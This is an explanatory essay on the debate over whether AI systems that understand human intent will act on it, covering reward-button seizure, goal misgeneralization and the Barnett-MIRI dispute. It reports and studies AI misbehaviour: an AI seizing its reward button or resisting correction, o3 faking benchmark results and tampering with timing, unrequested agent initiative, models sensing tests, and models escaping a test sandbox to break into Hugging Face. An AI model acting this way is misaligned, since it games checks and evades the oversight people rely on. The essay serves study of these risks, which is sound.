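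private_messaging thought the robot would leave the button alone. During training it builds a model that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The model covers how the arm moves, how chalk marks the board, how to read the number there, and how to check whether it is prime. The result of that check is the predicted reward, and another part of the robot looks for the action with the highest prediction. The model does not include the button, so if the robot considers pressing it, the model predicts no new prime and therefore no reward. A robot with more foresight might realise that pressing the button would retrain it to want something else. It would then have a reason to avoid the button, because it would write fewer primes afterwards. It might even write on the blackboard, asking people not to push its arm against the button.

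The opponent thought the robot would press the button, because the training never stops. If people began to reward square numbers instead, the robot would switch to squares. If something knocked its arm against the button, the same training would teach it to press the button again. On this view, the robot's terminal goal is reward and it writes primes to get it, whereas private_messaging thought that primes were the terminal goal and reward was only how the robot came to want them.

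An invented example shows how far the two could agree. Suppose the robot keeps an estimate *V* of the reward each action brings. Each time it tries an action and receives reward *r*, it corrects the estimate by a tenth of the error:

New *V* = *V* + 0.1 × (*r* − *V*)

The robot has already learned that writing a prime brings 1 unit of reward. Holding down the button would bring 5, but the robot has never done it and estimates its reward at 0, so it writes primes. An accidental press raises the estimate to 0.5, a second press to 0.95, and a third to 1.355. From then on, the robot prefers the button.

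private_messaging accepted that accidents would teach the robot to press the button, but denied that it could predict the reward before it had connected the two. So they disagreed about how the robot would ever come to make those first presses, while it still expected more from primes. The opponent thought it would explore. A robot that expects to run for a long time does well to spend some of that time on actions it hasn't tried, and it would probably find any button within reach. An AI that could edit itself would know about the button anyway.

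If the robot explores at random, it will eventually press the button three times. But if it chooses what to try, it can avoid the button, just as a sensible person who has never taken cocaine avoids it because he predicts that he would want more. This works only if the robot already cares more about primes than about reward.

They also meant different things by what "the robot" knows. private_messaging separated the learning algorithm, which is simple and understands nothing, from the model it builds, which may become very clever about chalk and numbers. In another argument about reward buttons, a commenter complained that people kept confusing how smart a neural network becomes with the quality of the algorithm that adjusts it. private_messaging's opponent assumed that a clever enough model would include the robot's own training, and that the robot would welcome any adjustment that brought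 it more reward. private_messaging thought this would happen only if someone deliberately built a more complicated and less useful design.

Another commenter said that Broolucks was describing a *value learner*, not a standard *reinforcement learner*. Roughly, a reinforcement learner in this sense tries to get as much reward as possible, while a value learner treats reward as evidence about what is worth doing. A value learner has no reason to press its own button, just as a student who wants to know whether her essay is good has no reason to write an A on it herself.

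Theory supports the reply about "Bad AI!" for at least one ideal machine. AIXI is a mathematical description of a reinforcement learner that makes the best possible use of its evidence. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, it eventually hijacks its reward, so nobody could get it to solve arbitrary tasks. The reply was explicitly about machines like AIXI, but no real computer could run AIXI, and Broolucks and private_messaging were talking about learners that people could build.

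Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* reaches a similar conclusion about a more realistic design. If programmers connect the reward of a certain type of brain-like AI to a button on the wall, he expects that the AI will generally come to want them to press it. He compares the button to an addictive drug, which a person or animal wants again after a few doses.

People also press a button before every reward in the blackboard example, so what the robot learns may depend on what it can see. If its camera shows only the blackboard, primes are its best predictor of reward. If the camera also shows the button, that is a better predictor, because people will sometimes overlook a prime or press by mistake. Training that rewards accurate prediction would then push the robot towards the opponent's version. A superintelligence would almost certainly know about its button, but by then it might already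 have settled on primes.

### What it would do with the button

Broolucks thought that even an AI that seized its button might not be a threat. It could build a spaceship, take the button and a large battery into intergalactic space, and keep pressing it there, where nobody would bother to follow. A commenter called TheOtherDave came to see some sense in this, since an AI that only wants its button pressed might eventually have enough matter, while a paperclip maximizer can always use more.

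wedrifid, another commenter, thought it was overwhelmingly obvious that the AI would kill everyone first. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might come after the button. The AI would also want to keep pressing for as long as the universe could supply energy, so more resources would always be useful.

private_messaging doubted that it would care about time at all. Its total reward is just a number that its hardware works out from the reward signal and a clock. If it could alter both, it could give itself the equivalent of an eternity of reward in an instant and would have no reason to last any longer. And if the button relieved something like an itch, the AI might have no reason to preserve itself in the first place, since a machine that no longer exists does not itch.

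So how dangerous the AI is depends on whether it can be satisfied. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended motivations will quite plausibly take few resources to satisfy, and gives some form of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate. It suggests that developers consider satisfying such preferences as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously, because refusing could needlessly make it their adversary. That might work for TheOtherDave's AI, but not for wedrifid's, which nobody would have enough resources to satisfy.

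### What people intend, what they reward and what training instils

wedrifid also answered the claim that AI programs fail early and hard. Most do, but the programs that matter here are the few that work well enough to become powerful. wedrifid's example turned out to be Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program, which entered a tournament of the game Traveller in 1981. Players had a fixed budget and had to design the best fleet they could. As wedrifid remembered it, Eurisko built tiny unarmoured boats that each carried one large weapon, which the rules allowed but the organisers had not had in mind. It won. The organisers revised the rules, and it won again the next year. They then announced that they would end the tournament if it won a third time, so Lenat stopped entering. wedrifid thought anyone could get a feel for the problem by running a game of Dungeons & Dragons for players who exploit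 every rule.

Broolucks replied that wedrifid had mentioned only two of three distinct things: what the makers intend, what the reward measures, and what training actually instils in the AI.

The tournament's organisers wanted X but wrote rules for Y, and Eurisko gave them Y. An AI that maximised its reward perfectly would also pursue Y, and if Y is "have the button pressed", it would seize the button. But Broolucks argued that perfect maximisers are impossible, so a real AI will pursue some other goal, Z, and nobody can say what Z is without knowing how the training works. Z might even be the same as X. In that case the genie would know that it could get more reward by seizing the button, but wouldn't care. Broolucks thought it just as naive to assume that an AI will pursue its literal reward as to assume that it will somehow work out what you meant and do it.

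Z can differ from both X and Y even if the reward is perfect. Suppose the trainers want the robot to write primes and reward it only for primes, so that X and Y agree. They train it only on the numbers from 7 to 48, where a number is prime exactly when it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The robot could learn this simpler test and earn full reward throughout training. When it later worked with larger numbers, it would write 49, which is not prime because it equals 7 × 7.

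Broolucks went on to guess that training was probably safe, reasoning that if the AI works as intended at first, training must have produced the Z its makers wanted. As the robot example shows, that doesn't follow, because many versions of Z can pass the same training. Good behaviour rules out only the versions that would have caused trouble during training. So although Broolucks was right that an unknown Z shouldn't be assumed dangerous, you can't assume it is safe either.

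Researchers now call this *goal misgeneralization*: an AI learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to act differently from what its makers intended in new situations. They distinguish it from *reward hacking*, in which the AI earns reward in a way its makers did not intend. It can be hard to tell which has happened. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes discusses o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025 that sometimes lied and cheated. It may have been rewarded for cheating in training, which would be reward hacking. Or the training may have been impossible to cheat but made the model ruthless about getting results, which led it to lie and cheat when people used it. Byrnes says we don't know whether o3 cheated in training at all. Stricter grading would prevent reward hacking, but it would not have helped if the grading was already perfect.

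Broolucks expected that once Z was in control, it would be impossible to displace. The AI would then resist the temptation of the button, which would be reassuring if Z were what people wanted, but it would also resist correction. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an AI must already have some values when its training starts, because without them it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. Like the seed, it will usually protect those values. The problem is worse if the AI learns on the job, because what it does at work affects what it will be taught. For example, an AI that has come to value finishing houses quickly might stop showing people its plans because they keep correcting them. Similarly, the robot with the blackboard will lose its mistaken goal if somebody checks 49 and withholds the reward, but if it could foresee this and keep people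 from checking, it would go on to write 77 and 91.

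## Language models and the dispute over what the argument predicted

Broolucks and private_messaging were arguing about trained AIs that did not exist yet. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, anyone could give a trained AI instructions and see that it usually did what they meant. It also gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Some people thought this refuted the genie argument, while the argument's defenders thought the evidence had no bearing on it.

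The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell revived the charge of "dumb superintelligence" the same year, in the Munk debate on AI risk. She discussed an AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to get rid of humans because they emit the carbon. She called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than humans in every respect and still not understand why they had made the request. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a post from October 2023, treats this as a crux of the disagreement about AI risk and reports hearing it from other well-informed doubters. Loosemore had made the same objection, and Bensinger's answer to him still applies, since the machine may understand the request perfectly without adopting the intention behind it. Matthew Barnett's objection, posted on LessWrong that same month, was harder to answer because he had already accepted Bensinger's distinction.

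### Barnett's case

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett wrote that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares should probably now think that making AI safe is easier than they once thought. He said explicitly that he was not accusing them of predicting that AIs would fail to understand human values, and he agreed that they had always expected extra difficulty in getting an AI to care about those values.

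He was interested in a problem that people at MIRI called *value identification* or *value specification*. To solve it, you need an explicit function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards. An AI can understand human values without giving you such a function, because it might lie about them or say nothing.

Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being this function. You can describe an outcome to it, ask how good the outcome is, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. That answer could replace U in the formula for expected score. Barnett said this would arguably provide a score worth caring about, though it would not make any machine care about it.

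The example of the burning building illustrates Barnett's point. The user of the Outcome Pump entered his mother's distance from the centre of the building, which left out her health, her fear and the dog. If GPT-4 could have rated each possible future for him, it would have put "carried out unhurt" far above "thrown out by an explosion". Yudkowsky had written that all the judgements you would make fit into a finite description, though not a small one. Barnett took him to mean that the problem was to get those judgements out of your head and into the wish. On that reading, a model is good enough if it judges outcomes as well as an ordinary person does.

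Barnett cited MIRI's old papers and talks as evidence that it had expected this to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said that most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the maximising machinery to the result. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected two hard problems, and that the first had turned out easier than it expected.

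He suspected that MIRI had misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. If AIs learn to understand language only just before they become superhuman, that understanding comes too late to help anyone write the AIs' goals. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AIs this good at language before AIs could match humans in general science. This concession matters because his 2013 case against relying on an AI's understanding of English assumed the opposite order. Others pointed out that the commenter had claimed only that superintelligence would follow language within a few decades, which could still prove true.

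### What MIRI's side said it had meant

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He called the difference between predicting accurately and shaping preferences a central divide in his thinking. Barnett answered that he had never attributed that view to Yudkowsky, and quoted the sentences in which he had denied doing so. Much of the discussion consisted of similar disputes over what each side had claimed.

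Yudkowsky had a further point, which another commenter later set out in steps. Human values take a lot of information to specify. Whatever process produces an AI will give it some values, and simple values are much more likely to arise by chance than complicated ones. So an AI will have human values only if somebody steers it towards them, and nobody knows how to do that. On this account, the complexity of human values was meant to show that an AI won't acquire them by chance, not that it would have trouble learning about them.

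One reader summed up Barnett's answer as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. The values may be enormously complicated, but pointing to them takes only a few bits of information. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

A defender of MIRI's view replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slower than a superintelligence and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself and use everything the AI knows. They are right that the model is a far better adviser than the stranger. But even a very wise person on the phone would be a bad safeguard, because a superintelligence that wanted a particular answer could probably talk that person into it.

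Another commenter asked how complicated a goal is given what the AI already knows. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it takes a million bits to describe human values from scratch, and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal. Training would then have essentially no chance of producing human values unaided. But a language model already contains a description of them, so pointing to "what people value" might take only 30 bits. Barnett's optimism comes from this reduction. However, the model also contains a description of what people approve of, and pointing to that might take 20 bits. Training would then be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to produce an AI that seeks approval. The developers would need some way to overcome that advantage, but the two goals give the same answer in nearly every case they can check.

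Soares made a similar point without the arithmetic. He said the hard part of specifying values is singling out something that stays good when a very powerful machine pursues it as hard as it can, not getting an AI to know that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He recalled an old example of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI isn't sure whether its goal is what humans value or what they give a thumbs-up to. It could test this by constructing something that looks good to them but isn't. They would give it a thumbs-up, and the AI would conclude that its goal is to get their approval.

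Barnett asked whether Soares thought ordinary people could single out such things. Soares said they couldn't do it directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a process that would find the answer. He didn't think learning values was all that hard if the indirect approach worked, and he thought most of the difficulty lay in getting an AI to aim at anything in particular. When Barnett pressed him to name something the next models would be unable to do, he proposed training a model only on text from 1990 or earlier and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. This prediction tests the relevant ability only tangentially, as Soares said, because a model could fail the test and still be an excellent judge of outcomes.

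According to a reply defending MIRI, the broom floods the room because even a small task like filling a cauldron is hard to write as something to maximise, not because the broom misunderstands "fill". Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and is 99% sure that it is full. If another bucket would make it 99.9% sure, it will fetch one, because nothing in the score counts against a wet floor. A commenter answered that people were already training AIs to do small tasks without side effects like this, so the theory must be missing something. He expected MIRI to say that such training would stop working once AIs made plans too complicated for people to supervise.

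Barnett found one passage that is awkward for MIRI. Arbital's page on the "problem of fully updated deference" says we would ideally like a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns our true intended notion of value. This "probably solves the whole problem", it says, since a superintelligence could work out the facts for itself. Bensinger had just said he didn't think MIRI ever considered an explicit function of this kind an important part of the problem. The passage suggests that someone there did, although it asks for our true notion of value "in all its glory", which is much more than an ordinary person's verdict on a described outcome. Bensinger also said that, in retrospect, MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained AI to adopt the goal its training was meant to give it.

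Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, asked Barnett what he would do with his function. Barnett's rough plan was to have one model grade outcomes, use the grades to train a more capable AI, and assume that somebody had solved inner alignment. He thought this would probably work to his satisfaction, though it would need a lot of engineering. Kokotajlo said that solving inner alignment, as Barnett described it, sounded like basically the whole problem. By then they agreed on most of the remaining work. Barnett thought a large part of the original work was finished, while MIRI's side thought that part had never been the obstacle.

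### Does the genie care too much?

Barnett also read Bensinger's title as describing a genie that cares *too much* about the utility function its programmers gave it. On this reading, the genie maximises that function exactly, against their intentions, rather than understanding an order and disobeying it out of indifference.

This fits the text of the 2013 post, but a critic replied that the title was then pretty misleading. The critic added that the argument assumes a hand-written utility function, so it doesn't apply to language models or many other designs, and that "doesn't care" should be "might not care". The critic thought people were still arguing about the post ten years later because it had always been unclear. In the critic's view, its argument was meant to show that an AI is very likely to misunderstand human values, but it suggested only that this was possible.

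GPT-4 does not contain anything like X, the block of code that Bensinger asked Loosemore to imagine, so the critic is right that the story of the seed does not describe it. "Might not" is also closer to what Bensinger argued. In the body of the post, he says that superintelligence doesn't *imply* that the genie's goals match your values. That claim does not depend on anyone having written the goals by hand. It needs only some gap between what an AI can represent and what it tries to bring about, and Broolucks's distinction between what people reward and what training instils allows for such a gap in a trained AI. But without the hand-written goal, the post gives much less reason to think the gap is *likely*. (Bensinger told Barnett that he thought he had come up with the phrase in the title, though not with the idea.)

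A year later, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language, and restated his main point more simply. He said that around 2015, many people on LessWrong expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would follow to its logical extreme. He argued that language models instead usually do what the user meant. Because this claim is about the models' behavior, "it knows but doesn't care" does not answer it.

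MIRI's side can still say that it expected trouble only from much more capable systems. Barnett acknowledged this reading elsewhere and rightly thought it could save the theory from refutation by GPT-4. But if a flawed AI might behave well while it is weak, as Yudkowsky warned in his first comment under the 2013 post, then good behaviour from a weak AI cannot support the theory either.

### The note of May 2024

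In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected it to be very difficult to get superintelligences to understand or predict human values, which "would obviously be false". The essay was about how much information human values contain, which he said matters to what you must get a superintelligence to *want* but not to what it could understand. He also pointed out that the essay's example was not about an AI.

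The part about understanding is well supported, at least for superintelligences. Bensinger's post says that the genie should understand your meaning better than you do, and nobody on MIRI's side objected in 2013. Critics had more success with the last part. One critic found another early Yudkowsky essay that links to the Outcome Pump story when describing people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI". The Outcome Pump has no mind, but readers who took the story as a parable about AI were reading it as Yudkowsky had used it. A reviewer of Barnett's post thought that nearly everyone in the field had changed their minds since 2007 about whether people could safely extract rough human values, and that many had forgotten doing so.

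Barnett answered the note, though he didn't know whether it was aimed at him. He argued that if you had a function that evaluated outcomes well, you would only have to get an AI to care about that function, which is simple to point to, rather than about something as complicated as human values. Yudkowsky replied that you can't hook a function up to an AI directly, because something physical has to compute it. If that something is a person pressing a button, the AI may come to care about the button. He added that even a perfect evaluator would leave the main problem unsolved, because nobody knew how to get an AI to aim at anything.

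One commenter illustrated this with a story about growing meat from cow cells. Alice needs cells with about 500 genetic differences from ordinary ones. Bob tells her that researchers have published a score that predicts from a cell's genome how well it will grow. But in her world it costs $1 billion to read one genome, so she can't use the score to choose her cells. She knows far more about which cells she needs, but is not much closer to getting them. The analogy assumes that such a score is too expensive to use, which Barnett disputes. Developers can run a language model millions of times during training for very little money, so the equivalent of Bob's score may be cheap to use.

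### Does a model want what it describes?

In its replies, MIRI assumed that GPT-4 only *predicts* what people value. A commenter under Barnett's post asked how anyone knew that. People kept saying that developers weren't really getting an AI to care about something, and the commenter asked what it would mean for that claim to be true or false, and what they had observed inside the model that would settle it.

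Max H, another commenter, answered that a language model can only output probabilities for the next piece of text, and the surrounding software decides what to do with them. He would readily accept that an exact emulation of a human brain had preferences, but he saw nothing in GPT-4 close enough to what a brain does. This is a reasonable ground for doubt, but a weaker one than it seems, because a person who could communicate only by giving odds on the next word might still want things.

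Vojta Kovarik shared MIRI's general view but gave up this part of it. He said that current models *do* care about our preferences, and that the problem was always to get powerful AIs to care about them *robustly*. They would have to care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, apply them properly in new situations, and keep doing so under much greater pressure to get results. He said he would change his mind if developers could make a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. His version is easier to test than the 2013 one because he named a result that would count against it. It is also a different claim, and it would have surprised most people who argued in the original thread.

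Yudkowsky thought the arrival of language models was a small point in favour of safety, because sentences people can read might play a central part in an AI's thinking. He saw AI's origin in deep learning, the method behind these models, as a huge point against safety, because nobody can see in detail how the resulting systems work. He also thought a model of how people talk about morality was the wrong thing to put in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as having little impact on the world, which he said are not in the training text because humans don't have them. Someone replied that humans still talk about such goals a great deal, and that this is enough for a model to learn what the words mean.

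He and Soares restated the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers don't write an AI's goal but grow the AI by adjusting it until it behaves well in training, and that it ends up with wants related to, but different from, what they trained for. He and Soares compare this with human evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. This version answers the critic who said that the 2013 argument applied only to hand-written goals. However, it relies on a forecast about training instead of a mistake in code, and experiments on today's models provide direct evidence about that forecast.

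### Using the model's understanding to train it

A later commenter in the 2013 thread observed that developers had since used AIs' grasp of ethics to shape the AIs' motives. *Constitutional AI Alignment* describes one method, introduced by Anthropic in 2022. The developers write a constitution, a set of short statements about how they want the AI to behave. One early statement was a request for the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible". A language model judges which possible answer best fits the statement, and the developers train an AI to produce answers that get good judgements.

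The method is close to Barnett's proposal, because the model's judgement serves as the scoring function. It also resembles the approach that Bensinger thought unpromising in 2013, in which programmers rely on an AI to understand an English sentence. He objected that they could not use an understanding that did not exist yet, but this no longer applies, because the judging model exists before the AI they are training. Its understanding affects that AI only because people built a training process that connects the two. The method is therefore consistent with Bensinger's main claim, that understanding would not be linked to an AI's goals unless somebody linked it, but it counts against his view of how hard the linking would be.

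Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic later tested how far this kind of training carries over (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested the models on fictional dilemmas of their own. Misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

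These results count against the view that a model's understanding of ethics is simply unconnected to what it does. Teaching the model to reason about right and wrong changed its behaviour in situations it had not trained on, and did so better than training it to give the right answers. Broolucks's critics would expect the second method to fail as it did. Like the robot that learned to recognise primes only up to 48, the model trained on answers learned something that worked on the test but not elsewhere. The results weaken the claim that developers have no idea how to make a model that understands ethics also care about it, but they don't show what a superintelligence would do or whether this model valued good behaviour for its own sake.

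### Models that know better

Other experiments look for cases where a model knows what people want and does something else.

The most everyday example concerns poetry. Every week for about a year, the writer Gwern asked ChatGPT to write a non-rhyming poem, and it kept producing rhymes. In a separate session, it could correctly distinguish what rhymed from what didn't. When he criticised a poem, it would identify the rhyming words correctly and then rhyme again. An older, much weaker model that had not been trained on human ratings wrote a non-rhyming poem when he gave it a comparable request. Gwern blamed that training, though another commenter suspected a more general weakness in handling the form of words. If Gwern was right, the developers had instilled a habit that nobody wanted and that persisted despite the model's knowledge of what rhymed. However, a habit is much less than a goal,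 and ChatGPT did not plan ways to bring about more rhymes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported behaviour closer to that of Bensinger's genie in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one of its tests, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster version of a program. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed very fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time.

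This is a small example of what Kruel had found so implausible, a program that could say what the user meant but had not done it. The test supports the claim that understanding doesn't guarantee compliance, which is the part of the 2013 argument that applies to AIs of any strength. What o3 "knew" is somewhat uncertain because METR asked after the fact, and a person who takes a shortcut without thinking may also agree, when asked, that it was cheating. Because the developers could see the cheating, the test provides no evidence about Bensinger's further claim that nobody would be able to correct such an AI once it was powerful.

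### The genie coefficient

Each of these experiments covers one kind of task. In a July 2026 essay in Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed a general measure, the *genie coefficient*, of the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

The essay distinguishes two ways for an AI to behave like a genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his golden touch, does the wrong thing, such as buying a coffee plantation when you ask for coffee. A "golem" genie does the right thing but causes harm in the process, for example by hacking the airline to book the flight you wanted. An ordinary error, like giving you last quarter's figures, counts as neither.

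They thought the problem had become urgent because AI systems now act for people instead of just answering them. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web application. It found the bug, but it also opened browsers, wrote a screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server, none of which he had asked for. He called it "relentlessly proactive". This did no harm, and many users would be delighted by it, but they might be less pleased if a model with access to a bank account took as much initiative.

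Testers would measure the coefficient by giving an AI realistic tasks, each with a shortcut that satisfies the literal request but that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would have no honest solution, so the AI would have to admit failure or cheat. The testers would run the same model with more and less freedom to act, to see which restrictions prevent bad behaviour. They would weigh each failure by the harm it could do, and judge the AI by its worst behaviour. They would also have to measure how much work it got done, because otherwise an AI could get a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

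Nobody has published a measurement yet. Even a good one would not by itself test Bensinger's claim, because the coefficient measures what an AI does, not what it knew. An AI that buys a coffee plantation because it misunderstood you gets the same score as one that knew you would be furious. Testers could separate the two cases by borrowing METR's question and asking the AI whether the user would have wanted what it did. If an AI failed 20 tasks out of 100 and answered no for 15 of them, better language skills might prevent the other five failures but would do little to prevent those 15.

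The coefficient would also give a low score to an AI that behaves well only while somebody is watching. A reader of the essay pointed out that AIs can tell when they are being tested, or soon will be able to. Another reader objected to the advice that testers use a walled-off copy of a real system and make misbehaviour tempting. That same week, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models, running without their usual safeguards in a test of their hacking skills, had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.
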